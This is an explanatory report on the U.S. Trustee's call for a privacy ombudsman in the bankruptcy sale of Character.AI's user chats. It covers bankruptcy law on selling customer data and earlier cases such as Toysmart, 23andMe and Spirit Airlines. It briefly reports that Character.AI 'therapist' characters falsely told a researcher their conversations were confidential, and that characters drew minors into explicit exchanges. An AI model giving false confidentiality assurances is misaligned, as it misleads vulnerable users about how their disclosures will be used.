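# The Justice Department's request for a privacy ombudsman in the sale of Character.AI's chat data

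## The request and the bankruptcy law behind it

Character.AI is a chatbot service on which people converse with fictional characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put nearly all its assets up for sale, including customer data. The U.S. Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies in the region for the Justice Department, objected on 27 October in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. The Trustee argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data "absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman", an independent person who advises the judge on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale*, 2026). Smalley reported the request on 30 October in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).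 The court later ordered an appointment, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) cites.

Whether the federal Bankruptcy Code required the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman depends more on what the privacy policy promised on the day the company filed for bankruptcy than on how private the chats are.

### Chapter 11 and the sale of a company's assets

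Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating, under court supervision, while it restructures or sells its assets. Character Technologies filed under it (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). Lawyers call the company the debtor, and the property it owns when it files becomes the estate, which is used to pay its creditors. Existing management normally keeps control of the estate, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas describes as a strong presumption in *In re Samy*. A debtor that stays in possession has most of a trustee's powers, so where the Bankruptcy Code uses the word "trustee" for the seller, in a case like this one it means the company itself and not the U.S. Trustee, who is a different person and does not sell the assets.

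A bankrupt furniture shop can keep selling sofas without permission because those are everyday sales, but it needs the court's approval to sell the shop, the brand and the customer list. This is called a section 363 sale, after the section of the Bankruptcy Code that allows it. The debtor often signs first with a stalking horse bidder, a buyer whose agreed offer sets the minimum that others must beat at auction. The judge then considers the winning bid at a sale hearing. A judge who approves it signs a sale order and can attach conditions.

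Judges tend to defer to the debtor's business judgment, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri explained in 2025 when it approved the sale of a genetic-testing company in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. When a debtor sells substantially all its assets, that court also looks for a sound business purpose, proper notice, a fair price and no unfair advantage to insiders or particular creditors. Those tests protect creditors and were not designed to protect the people whose data is sold.

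A completed sale is also hard to undo. Under section 363(m), a successful appeal does not invalidate a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court put the sale on hold during the appeal. Customer protections therefore have to come before the sale order or be part of it, which helps explain why the Trustee objected more than a month before the sale hearing.

Under federal law, each U.S. Trustee supervises the administration of Chapter 11 cases within a region, according to the U.S. Trustee Program's *Operating Guidelines and Reporting Requirements for Chapter 11 Cases* (2026). The U.S. Trustee for Regions 3 and 9 signed the objection in the Character.AI case. Press reports attribute the request to the Executive Office for U.S. Trustees, the program's head office. A U.S. Trustee may object and argue in court, but only the judge can approve or refuse a sale.

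Customer data can be part of a bankruptcy sale because it is property that buyers will pay for. In a practice note for bankruptcy lawyers, the law firm Blank Rome (2020) groups customer lists and personal information with goodwill, domain names and social media accounts as intangible assets that can belong to the estate. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, companies use personal data to predict and influence what people buy, and a debtor short of cash is likely to sell it. An AI company has a further market for its data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, writes that Character Technologies was offering its models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or licence. Creditors benefit from a higher price, but users get no share of it just for being users.

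### When the Code restricts a sale of customer data

Congress added the rules on customer data in 2005, after failed internet retailers had tried to sell their customer lists. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), the law defined personally identifiable information (PII), limited a debtor's ability to sell it, and created a process for such sales centred on the ombudsman.

The limit is in section 363(b)(1), as an exception to the general power to sell. Under the official text in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the exception applies when two conditions are met. The debtor, when offering a product or service, must have disclosed to an individual a "policy prohibiting the transfer of personally identifiable information" to persons not affiliated with the debtor, and that policy must have been in effect on the date the bankruptcy case began. Otherwise, this part of the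 Code treats the customer database much like the debtor's other property.

If both are present, the debtor may not sell PII to anyone except by one of two routes:

- Under subparagraph (A), the sale is consistent with the policy.
- Under subparagraph (B), the court approves the sale after the appointment of an ombudsman, notice and a hearing. The judge must consider the facts, circumstances and conditions of the sale, and must find that "no showing was made" that it would violate other applicable law.

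To make the finding in (B), the judge has to determine only that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful, not that it is lawful. An objector who suspects a breach of a state privacy statute therefore has to prove it. The Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) stresses for creditors that the two routes do not amount to a ban. A company that promised never to sell its customers' data can still sell it by the longer route.

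Much can depend on which document counts as the policy "in effect", and the parties in the 23andMe case disputed this. The ombudsman argued that the policy might differ between customers, depending on the terms in force when each signed up, and that it should include privacy assurances published elsewhere on the company's website. The Missouri court disagreed and took the policy to be the formal document, "as a lawyer would understand that term", in its current version on the filing date. The judge reasoned that the phrase is mainly used to settle whether the court must appoint an ombudsman. Courts usually have to decide that quickly and with little information, so it would make no sense to require them to study years of old policies and web pages first.

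An obvious drawback of this reading is that a company can loosen its policy shortly before it files. The judge acknowledged this, citing the law professor Christopher Bradley, who had called the provision "an invitation for mischief". But the judge thought the mischief would be limited, because a court can appoint an ombudsman even when the Code does not require one, and is more likely to do so if someone points out a late change. A Missouri bankruptcy opinion does not bind a judge in Delaware, but the issue was relevant there because Character Technologies had updated its policy on 1 July 2026, when, according to the Trustee, it was looking for a buyer.

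In the same opinion, the judge rejected 23andMe's more ambitious argument that a sale consistent with its privacy policy under subparagraph (A) did not have to comply with state restrictions on transferring the data. 23andMe reasoned that the requirement to comply with other law appears only in subparagraph (B). The judge called the two subparagraphs "necessary but not sufficient conditions" for approval. As one illustration, the judge imagined a state law that forbids a video streaming service to disclose what its subscribers watch. On 23andMe's theory, a bankrupt service with a permissive privacy policy could have sold the viewing histories anyway. The court's reading is that a permissive policy saves the debtor the expense and delay of a compulsory ombudsman, but the state law still applies.

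### Whether a chat counts as PII

All of this applies only to PII, and the Code's definition is an old-fashioned one. Section 101(41A), in the official text on govinfo, the federal government's site for legal documents, has two tiers. The upper tier consists of details that an individual gave the debtor in order to obtain something mainly for personal, family or household use:

- a first name or initial together with a last name
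- a home address
- an email or other electronic address
- a telephone number dedicated to reaching the person at home
- a Social Security number
- a credit card number.

The lower tier covers information that counts only in connection with at least one of those details. It includes a birth date, a place of birth, and any other information about an identified individual that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying" that person.

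The upper tier does not list chat text, so a chat is PII only if it fits the catch-all. Suppose a user who registered with her email address tells a character about her panic attacks and mentions the names of her school and her brother. The company stores the conversation with her email address, and the details in it could help identify her, so on an ordinary reading it is PII. Suppose a second user, who also registered with his email address, pretends to be a dragon. His email address is PII, but nothing in his conversation would help anyone identify him, so on a strict reading the text is not PII.

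If the company deletes the names and email addresses before the sale, the first user's conversation is no longer connected with any item in the upper tier. It probably falls outside the definition too, unless she typed her full name or address into the chat itself, but it still mentions the school and the brother. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that what people tell chatbots can identify them even after a seller has removed their names. The definition handles this problem, called re-identification, badly because it depends on what is attached to a record and what disclosure "will" reveal, and doesn't mention what a patient reader could piece together. It also doesn't take sensitivity into account. Under section 101(41A), an email address always qualifies if the user supplied it to get the service, while a confession of suicidal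 thoughts has no special standing.

The Missouri court's decision on 23andMe offers some guidance. The company held DNA results electronically along with account details such as names and email addresses, and the judge wrote that this data "certainly qualifies as PII", without separating the results from the account details. There is a good argument for treating chats stored with a user's account the same way. Whether the chats themselves are PII hardly matters in a sale of the whole service, since a buyer needs the accounts to keep Character.AI running, and those contain email addresses. It matters a good deal in a sale of conversations alone, stripped of names, to a company that wants them as training data. The Trustee's request covered "other sensitive personal information" as well as PII, so it was broader than the definition.

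### What the ombudsman does

Section 332 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024) requires the court to order the U.S. Trustee to appoint an ombudsman when a debtor needs a hearing under subparagraph (B). The ombudsman must be a disinterested person, meaning someone with no stake in the case, and cannot be the U.S. Trustee. The trustee must make the appointment at least seven days before the hearing begins; the minimum was five days until a 2009 amendment.

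The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the court information to help it judge the proposed sale. That information may cover the debtor's privacy policy, the privacy consumers could lose or gain, other costs and benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman may not disclose any PII obtained in this role. Section 332 does not give the ombudsman power to stop a sale or rewrite its terms.

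The role is therefore purely advisory. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* explains that a judge may make the ombudsman's suggestions conditions of the sale, and a debtor may accept them voluntarily, but neither has to. The judge in the 23andMe case approved the sale even though the ombudsman had recommended getting separate consent from every customer before any transfer, and could not conclude that the sale would comply with state genetic-privacy laws. The Harvard note also questions the quality of the advice, finding that many reports consist largely of standard summaries of privacy law copied from earlier reports. The statute guarantees an ombudsman only one week, which does not encourage more careful work.

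The note also helps explain why requests like this one tend to come from the Justice Department. Any party may ask for an ombudsman, but the estate pays the fee, which leaves less for creditors, and the work can delay the sale, so debtors and creditors have reasons not to ask. A single customer seldom has enough at stake to go to court, and someone who wants the job of ombudsman has no standing to propose an appointment. That leaves the judge and the U.S. Trustee, who has many other duties and may overlook the issue.

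### Three policies compared

Suppose a chatbot company enters Chapter 11 and wants to sell its accounts, including email addresses and chats, to an unrelated buyer. The following cases differ only in the privacy policy in effect on the filing date.

If the policy reads "we never share your data", the exception applies, because the company has told its customers that it will not transfer their PII to outsiders. A sale to an outsider clearly breaks that promise, so the company cannot use subparagraph (A). It must use (B), which requires the court to order an ombudsman's appointment before it can approve the sale. Of the three policies, only this one makes an ombudsman compulsory.

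A policy that doesn't mention transfers doesn't prohibit them, so the exception doesn't apply and the company may use the general power to sell. The Missouri court reasoned similarly in a footnote, saying that a hypothetical debtor with no privacy policy ought to have "the greatest freedom to sell its assets". This part of the Code therefore gives customers who received no promise less protection than customers who received a promise that the company now wants to break. Other privacy law still applies to both groups.

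A company whose privacy policy says "we may transfer your data if we are sold" also avoids a compulsory ombudsman. If the policy makes no general promise of confidentiality, it does not prohibit the transfer. If the sentence is an exception to such a promise, the policy prohibits some transfers, but this sale is consistent with it and so satisfies subparagraph (A). 23andMe's policy allowed data to be transferred in a sale.

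A judge can still appoint an ombudsman in the second and third cases. The judge in the 2022 bankruptcy of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender, did so even though the sale complied with the company's policy, reasoning that "a neutral third party would be helpful" given the amount of data. Such appointments occur in a small minority of the cases involving data sales, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, which draws on Bradley's research. Zigterman (2025), in *Furniture Co. Avoids Privacy Ombudsman For Ch. 11 Auction*, reports that a Delaware judge declined in September 2025 to appoint an ombudsman for the sale of Walker Edison, an online furniture retailer.

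Character.AI's policy comes closest to the third example, but it allowed the company to "disclose" information in connection with a sale of its assets and did not mention selling or transferring the information. The Trustee called that wording ambiguous. The company replied that the wording permitted the sale, so no ombudsman was required, but said it would consent to one "under appropriate circumstances".

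## 2000 to 2026: how courts came to review sales of customer data

In 2000, a failed internet retailer first drew national attention by trying to sell its customer list. The same question has come up repeatedly since then: if a company promised never to share its customers' data with outsiders, does a buyer that takes over the whole business count as an outsider? The judge's answer largely decided the outcome of the 23andMe case. The question is less useful when a buyer wants only the data, as Google did in 2026 when it bid for Spirit Airlines' internal records.

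### Toysmart's promise

Toysmart.com was an online toy shop in Waltham, Massachusetts. It collected customers' names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences and family profiles, which included children's names and birthdates. From September 1999 its privacy policy told customers that this information "is never shared with a third party". On 22 May 2000 the company announced that it was closing and selling its assets, and it offered the customer list for sale. Its creditors filed a bankruptcy petition against it on 9 June.

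The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, learned of the problem from TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal. The FTC sued on 10 July, alleging that Toysmart had misled consumers, in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, by promising never to share their information and then offering it for sale. The FTC relied on consumer protection law because the Bankruptcy Code then had no rule about customer lists.

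The two sides settled later that month. According to the FTC's announcement, Toysmart could sell the list only with the entire website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to become Toysmart's successor and follow its privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' opt-in consent before using their existing data in new ways. If the bankruptcy court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list. It also had to delete immediately anything it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. That part of the case was the FTC's first under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

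The five commissioners approved the terms three to two. Orson Swindle, who voted against, accepted that they were much better than an open auction but would have allowed no sale at all, because "'never' really means never". Sheila Anthony, the other dissenter, wanted customers to have notice and a choice, and did not think a buyer's similarity to Toysmart was an adequate substitute. Mozelle Thompson voted in favour but still urged any successor to let customers opt out.

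Forty-four state attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy and took a position close to Swindle's. They believed that even a sale to another toy seller with the same privacy policy would break the promise. In August 2000, Judge Carol Kenner postponed a ruling, saying none was needed until a buyer acceptable to the creditors came forward.

Disney ended the dispute by paying $50,000 for Toysmart's list of 250,000 customers, or 20 cents each, though it would never receive the data. Its subsidiary Buena Vista Internet Group, which owned 60% of Toysmart, had offered the same amount in the summer of 2000. The creditors held out for more, while privacy advocates wanted a court ruling that banned such sales. By January 2001 Toysmart had an offer of more than $100,000 from an unnamed company, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. The creditors, who claimed about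 $25 million, took Disney's offer anyway. Their lawyer explained that the list was becoming outdated and that a long court fight would bring in little more.

*FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001) recounts that Kenner approved the plan with one change. Toysmart's lawyers had to keep the list and destroy it once the creditors' claims were satisfied, so it never passed to Disney's subsidiary.

The settlement protected Toysmart's customers but left the law unclear. Warren Agin, a Boston lawyer who chaired an American Bar Association subcommittee on electronic transactions in bankruptcy, told InternetNews that Toysmart had routinely given customers' addresses to United Parcel Service to deliver their toys. Nobody would call that a privacy violation, although it literally broke the promise about third parties. Agin thought neither privacy law nor bankruptcy law made clear where expected sharing ends.

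### The compromise of 2005

Congress responded with an amendment by Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch, which became law in 2005 as part of a much larger bankruptcy act. Leahy told the Senate that the amendment was meant to prevent another case like Toysmart. He said that once a company promised to keep children's information confidential, the information would stay confidential.

The text does not go that far, since Congress did not adopt Swindle's ban, require customers' consent or limit sales to a qualified buyer. It provided for an ombudsman for customers, but creditors could still be paid from the sale of data that a company had promised never to transfer. Bradley's 2023 study, *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, accepts that the law might stop an exact repeat of Toysmart but argues that Leahy oversold it.

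Part of Bradley's argument concerns sales that the rule does not reach, even when the privacy policy forbids them:

- The rule applies to section 363 sales but not to sales under a reorganisation plan, the document that settles what creditors receive at the end of a Chapter 11 case. Caesars, the casino company, sold millions of customers' information in a bankruptcy without an ombudsman, and Bradley gives this gap as at least one reason. He found no case in which a court appointed an ombudsman to review a sale under a plan.
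- It does not apply to sales in the ordinary course of business, which may help a company that regularly sold data before it failed.
- It does not cover information that the company obtained from someone other than the customer, such as a data broker.

The first exemption has some justification, because a plan must not rely on "any means forbidden by law" and creditors usually have more time and information to examine a plan than a quick sale. But Bradley notes that the Code does not require anyone to notify the customers or the FTC. This gap did not affect Character Technologies' case because the company chose a section 363 sale.

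### RadioShack and the influence of regulators

In 2015 the bankrupt electronics chain RadioShack put the personal information of more than 117 million people up for sale, although its privacy policy prohibited this. The data added to the price because a buyer who got the brand without the customer list would have had to find RadioShack's customers again.

In the RadioShack case, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, Elise Frejka, and the FTC sent her its views in a letter of 16 May. According to Bradley, the FTC's position was that customers are safer with a buyer that wants a continuing relationship with them, because such a buyer has its own reputation to protect. The Toysmart settlement used the same reasoning. Frejka and the regulators then worked out terms that protected much of the most sensitive information RadioShack had hoped to sell.

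Bradley treats the RadioShack case as a success, but an unusual one, because regulators and the press are rarely so active. An ombudsman cannot remove anything from a sale, but regulators can threaten to object, and a debtor that needs a quick sale has good reason to settle with them. The case is therefore better evidence of what an ombudsman can achieve with regulators' support than alone.

### Whether ombudsmen protect customers

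Bradley's is the most thorough study of how the system works. He assembled by hand a dataset of every case from 2005 to 2020 in which a company offered private data for sale, an ombudsman was appointed and the court received a written report. He used it to study who the ombudsmen were, what they charged and what they did. He also gathered evidence from dozens of other cases in which the parties made some effort to avoid an appointment. Because the main dataset includes only cases with a report, it is much better evidence of what ombudsmen do than of whether customers would have fared worse without them.

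Bradley concludes that the system is mostly "privacy theater", the privacy scholar Paul Schwartz's term for measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. Courts rarely appoint ombudsmen, and those they do appoint routinely apply a framework from a prominent FTC settlement. Their analysis seldom requires more expertise than most lawyers could acquire in a few hours of research. They also tend to favour the sale. Destroying the data would protect customers best, but Bradley finds that ombudsmen are generally reluctant to propose it.

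He describes how some ombudsmen have dealt with promises not to share data with third parties. In the bankruptcy of the department store chain Gottschalks, one reasoned that a buyer of the company takes its place and so is arguably "a new 'first party'". On that view, even a promise like Toysmart's might not prevent a sale. The argument has some force if the shop stays open and the buyer keeps the old policy, but it is much weaker if the buyer wants the customer list for a different business.

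Bradley also argues that customers need more protection from a failing company than from a healthy one. A company near its end cares less about its reputation, and a fine is little deterrent if it can't pay. It may also have lost the staff who kept its data secure. Ombudsmen have used this point to support sales. In a 2013 report on the bankruptcy of the shoe retailer Bakers Footwear, Fred Cate wrote that personal information might be safer with a solvent buyer than with a bankrupt company short of money and staff. Cate may well have been right about security, but a secure buyer can still use the data in ways customers never agreed to.

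The main argument for keeping ombudsmen is that without one, the judge might hear nothing about customers' privacy unless a regulator took an interest. Bradley accepts that most ombudsmen are capable privacy experts and that their work sometimes helps. Cassandra Porter, who has served as an ombudsman, wrote in 2017 that she was not "overly concerned" about her own data because she trusted her fellow ombudsmen to work diligently, though her own role means this is hardly independent evidence.

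Bradley proposes several changes. Courts could publish the reports, so that new ombudsmen could build on earlier work and the public could see what ombudsmen do. A lawyer from the U.S. Trustee's office or the FTC could take over the job. Congress could also tell ombudsmen to argue for consumers instead of advising neutrally, or require the seller to prove that a sale is lawful. This last change would probably matter most, because objectors now have to show that the sale would break the law.

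### 23andMe: a recommendation the court rejected

23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in St. Louis in March 2025. Hackers had stolen data on about 7 million of its customers in 2023. *The 23andMe Bankruptcy* (Guerrini and McGuire 2025) reports that the company first proposed to have its own independent "customer data representative" examine the sale, then dropped the idea and agreed to an ombudsman. The parties presented the agreement at a hearing on 29 April, so the judge, Brian Walsh, could approve an appointment without first deciding whether the Bankruptcy Code required one. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, became the ombudsman.

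On 11 June, Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages. He found that 23andMe had revised its privacy statement 22 times since 2007 and first expressly mentioned a transfer in bankruptcy in June 2022. According to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*, millions of customers had not logged in since then. Richards thought customers were far more likely to have noticed the company's prominent privacy promises than a technical clause deep in the statement. He told the judge that he could not "conclude with certainty" that a sale was consistent with what 23andMe had told its customers (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale*, 2025).

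Among state laws, Richards was most concerned about those that forbid transferring genetic data without explicit consent. He saw less risk under general privacy and health-data laws, because many make exceptions for bankruptcy. He concluded that without consent, the sale's drawbacks for customers outweighed the benefits of the research it would allow.

He mainly recommended getting every customer's consent before the sale or, failing that, having the buyer get it before using the data. He also recommended deleting the data of customers who did not consent, notifying all customers before the transfer, and giving relatives a way to close the accounts of people who had died. Several customers had written to him about how hard it was to close such accounts.

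*23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes Richards's report as "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". The firm argued that if 23andMe had sold itself a year earlier, outside bankruptcy, its privacy statement might well have covered the deal, and that Richards had not explained why customers would see a bankruptcy sale differently. Bradley's work suggests one answer, that a failing company has weaker reasons to choose its buyer carefully. The firm's other objection is harder to answer. It said Richards had not considered whether a buyer that took 23andMe's place and kept its promises would be acting consistently with the company's privacy policy.

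On 9 June, two days before the report, nearly 30 state attorneys general sued to stop 23andMe from auctioning genetic data "without customers' knowledge or consent", according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Expects Sale to Former CEO Will Close in Coming Weeks* (2025). The company's interim chief executive told Congress that nearly 2 million of its 15 million customers had asked it to delete their data since the bankruptcy filing, which probably explains why the judge cited a figure of about 13 million in an opinion later that month.

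The drug company Regeneron had agreed to pay $256 million for 23andMe but lost the final round of the auction to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that bid $305 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up TTAM in May to buy the company. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies and to keep letting customers delete their data. It also made binding commitments to add safeguards, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, a notice by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented 23andMe.

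Walsh approved the sale on 27 June without requiring consent. He wrote that the deal "involves a sale of customer data only in a technical sense" (OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025)). This is close to the Gottschalks ombudsman's reasoning, because customers would be dealing with much the same business, under the same policies and with its founder in charge.

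California appealed, arguing that its Genetic Information Privacy Act required consent. A lawyer from the state attorney general's office told a federal district judge that "Bankruptcy is not a hall pass to evade state law". A lawyer for the company replied that the Act regulated transfers of data, whereas TTAM was acquiring equity. This argument is legally neat, but it would let a seller avoid the consent rule by changing the form of the deal. iTiger's *US judge won't block 23andMe bankruptcy sale to co-founder* reports both sides' arguments.

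Walsh refused to delay the sale during the appeal, which he said was "likely to fail". He added that Californians "remain free to delete their accounts and data at any time" (Insurance Journal (2025)). The district judge, Matthew Schelp, also refused. He doubted that California could show the harm it needed to bring the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. The federal appeals court for the region then let the sale proceed.

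Other states were more satisfied. A lawyer for Oregon said the outcome met the states' concerns, and Missouri's attorney general claimed credit for "strong privacy protections". It is hard to say how much of this was due to Richards, because his report, the states' lawsuit and competition between two bidders all put pressure on the buyer within the same few weeks. He did not get the consent requirement he considered most important.

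Much also depended on who the buyer was. Ram, Prince and colleagues wrote in *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (*Science*, 2025) that customers might be relieved to see their data stay with the same leadership. They warned that existing law still failed to protect genetic data fully and that companies would sell such data again.

### Spirit Airlines and the data of employees

Spirit Airlines stopped flying on 2 May 2026. In August Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records for $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from the AI recruiting company Mercor. The records included roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, and Google wanted to use them to improve its products and AI models. Some accounts date the offer to October, when the ombudsman reported and members of Congress objected.

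Because Google was not taking over an airline, the parties could not argue that employees or passengers would be dealing with much the same business as before. They relied instead on removing personal details. The sale left out 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50.2 million loyalty-programme records, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), but it included more than 175,000 employee records. Google said that a third party would de-identify the data first and that Google would "not receive any personal information".

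The flight attendants' union objected that the deal's privacy protections were "consumer-facing", while the data being sold was "disproportionately employee-facing" (filing quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The union wanted the parties to remove everything that could identify its members, but it did not try to stop the sale.

*Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) reports that the asset list covered employee data going back to 1986, along with payroll records, tax forms and private messages that might mention someone's health, religion or union activity. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the union.

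The union also worried that the de-identified records would keep their "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person would stay linked. If the contractor replaces a flight attendant's name with the same code in every email, chat and time card, an AI model can learn how she handled a task across several systems, which is part of what makes the archive valuable. But someone who knows which flights she worked on a few dates might find her code and use it to find everything else she wrote. De-identified chatbot conversations carry a similar risk if all of one user's chats stay linked.

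An ombudsman reviewed the sale and told the court on 5 October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect the privacy of millions of consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. Consumers had a stake in the sale even without the passenger profiles, because the original sale schedule listed refund records among the data Google could receive after de-identification.

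The Code's data rule covers only what people provide as customers, not as employees. For example, it does not cover the bank details a flight attendant gives Spirit so that it can pay her. If she also bought a ticket, the rule would cover the details she gave for the booking but not her personnel file. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji add that most American privacy laws exclude workers too. A court can still consider employees' privacy when it decides whether to approve a sale, but the Code does not require it to appoint anyone to represent them.

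The union representing Spirit's flight attendants objected to the sale of the airline's data to Google and won substantial protections. Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). An independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, would review the de-identified data, and Google promised not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a notice on 17 November made the withdrawal conditional on a court order that kept these protections (Airways, *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*). Judge Sean Lane approved the sale the same day and found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with data protection laws.

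Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji had warned in October that employees could not enforce a promise Google made only in its contract with Spirit. The union's insistence on a court order partly addresses this problem, since a court can enforce its own orders. But a court order does not remove the risk of re-identification. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, "someone always finds an opening to connect all the data points".

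## Before the bankruptcy: what Character.AI collected and what it told users

Character.AI's chats were more personal than the records Google bought from Spirit Airlines, which were mostly about running an airline. Users wrote in their own time, for entertainment, company or advice, and many typed things they might not have told a friend. When a researcher asked five of the service's therapist and psychiatrist characters about privacy, all five generated assurances that the conversation was confidential, though the company's terms contained no such assurance.

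Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies in 2021. They opened the Character.AI website to the public in September 2022 and released a phone app in May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against the company. The service is free, with a paid version at $9.99 a month. A user picks a character, such as a celebrity, a cartoon hero or a generic therapist, and types to it. A large language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next, then writes a reply that fits the character's description and the conversation so far. Users can also make their own characters by supplying a name, a description and sample dialogue. By August 2025 the service reportedly had more than 100 million characters.

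### What the company held

The company collected a good deal more than the text of conversations:

- account details, including a profile, an email address and the birth date the user gave
- the chats themselves
- voice data from people who spoke to characters aloud, and any photos or videos they uploaded
- IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), general location and records of how long people used the service
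- risk scores for users the company had flagged.

Hengesbach and Winters (2026) found in *No license required* that Character.AI says it collects birth dates, location, chats and voice data. They work for two consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. They also noted that the terms of service let the company "distribute… commercialize and otherwise use" everything users submit. The company also used the researchers' email addresses to tell them that "Therapy bot" had written to them, with a link back to the chat.

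The detail about photos and videos comes from a letter that Winters sent to the bankruptcy judge on 12 November 2026. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the letter's description of the chat logs, which covers family conflicts, medical conditions, money worries, religious views and sexual orientation. Winters argued that people reveal more in conversation than on a social media profile because they are less guarded. *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general said characters had drawn both children and adults into explicit sexual exchanges, and that users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters.

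Constantin also reports that each chat in the proposed sale came with the user's profile and IP address. An IP address usually reveals a rough location and can help a company link a household's activity across websites, though it doesn't include anyone's name.

Unlike the data users supplied, the risk scores were assigned by Character.AI and record its opinion of a person. If a score reflected something like the danger of self-harm, it could do more damage than most of the chats if an employer or insurer obtained it. But the Bankruptcy Code's definition of PII hardly covers the scores, because a score does not help anyone contact or identify the person.

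### How many people used it

Court papers give different figures for the size of the service. Smalley reported that the U.S. Trustee's October 2026 filing put it at 12 million monthly users worldwide. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' notice to the court, filed two weeks earlier, gave more than 20 million.

The Trustee's figure is probably the better guide to the service's size when it went up for sale, because the higher figure is older. Kentucky used the higher figure in its January complaint, citing a statistics website's page from September 2025, while Hengesbach and Winters attributed it to the company. The service may well have lost users in the meantime, particularly after it stopped open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, but the two figures may also have been calculated differently.

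The states cited a different figure, more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States, which they took from Kentucky's complaint and which came from the company's own records. This can exceed the number of monthly users worldwide because an account normally remains in a company's records after its owner stops using it, and one person can open several. Accounts are the more useful measure for a privacy dispute, because someone who left in 2024 may still have years of conversations on the company's servers.

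About 2.1 million of those US accounts, or one in ten, belonged to users who had said they were under 18. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports the states' concern that the company may have recorded other children's data as adults' data. The true number of minors is probably higher, because children who wanted fewer restrictions had a reason to enter a false birth date, while few adults had any reason to pose as children.

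The Trustee's filing also put typical use at two hours a day, or 3,600 minutes a month. Kentucky cited a report from August 2025 that all users together spent more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting, which is about 100 minutes each for 20 million people. The two-hour figure therefore more likely describes regular users than everyone who opens the app at least once a month. The archive probably holds a handful of messages from many people and enormous records of others.

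### Limits on minors

According to Kentucky's complaint, Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in several steps. In December 2024 it limited minors to characters its safety staff had reviewed and stopped them from creating public characters. In March 2025 it began offering parents a summary of how long their child spent with each character, but not of what they discussed. A journalist soon found that a child could avoid the summaries by changing the email address on the account.

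The largest change came on 29 October 2025, when the company announced it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Under-18s could still use other features, such as Stories, in which a user sets up a scenario and AI characters act it out. The company also said it had begun using age-assurance technology in the United States. Until then, according to Kentucky, it had accepted whatever birth date a user typed.

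Kentucky alleges that the new checks do not work. It cites a December 2025 *60 Minutes* report in which researchers logged in with a false age after the company announced the changes. They also clicked past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts and kept chatting.

Even a perfect age check, combined with a ban on new conversations by minors, would not have deleted the chats that minors had already had. A 15-year-old who registered as a 20-year-old in 2023 appears as an adult in the company's records. A seller could therefore keep a promise to exclude every account marked as a minor's and still hand over the chats of children who had lied about their age.

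### Kentucky's allegations about children's data

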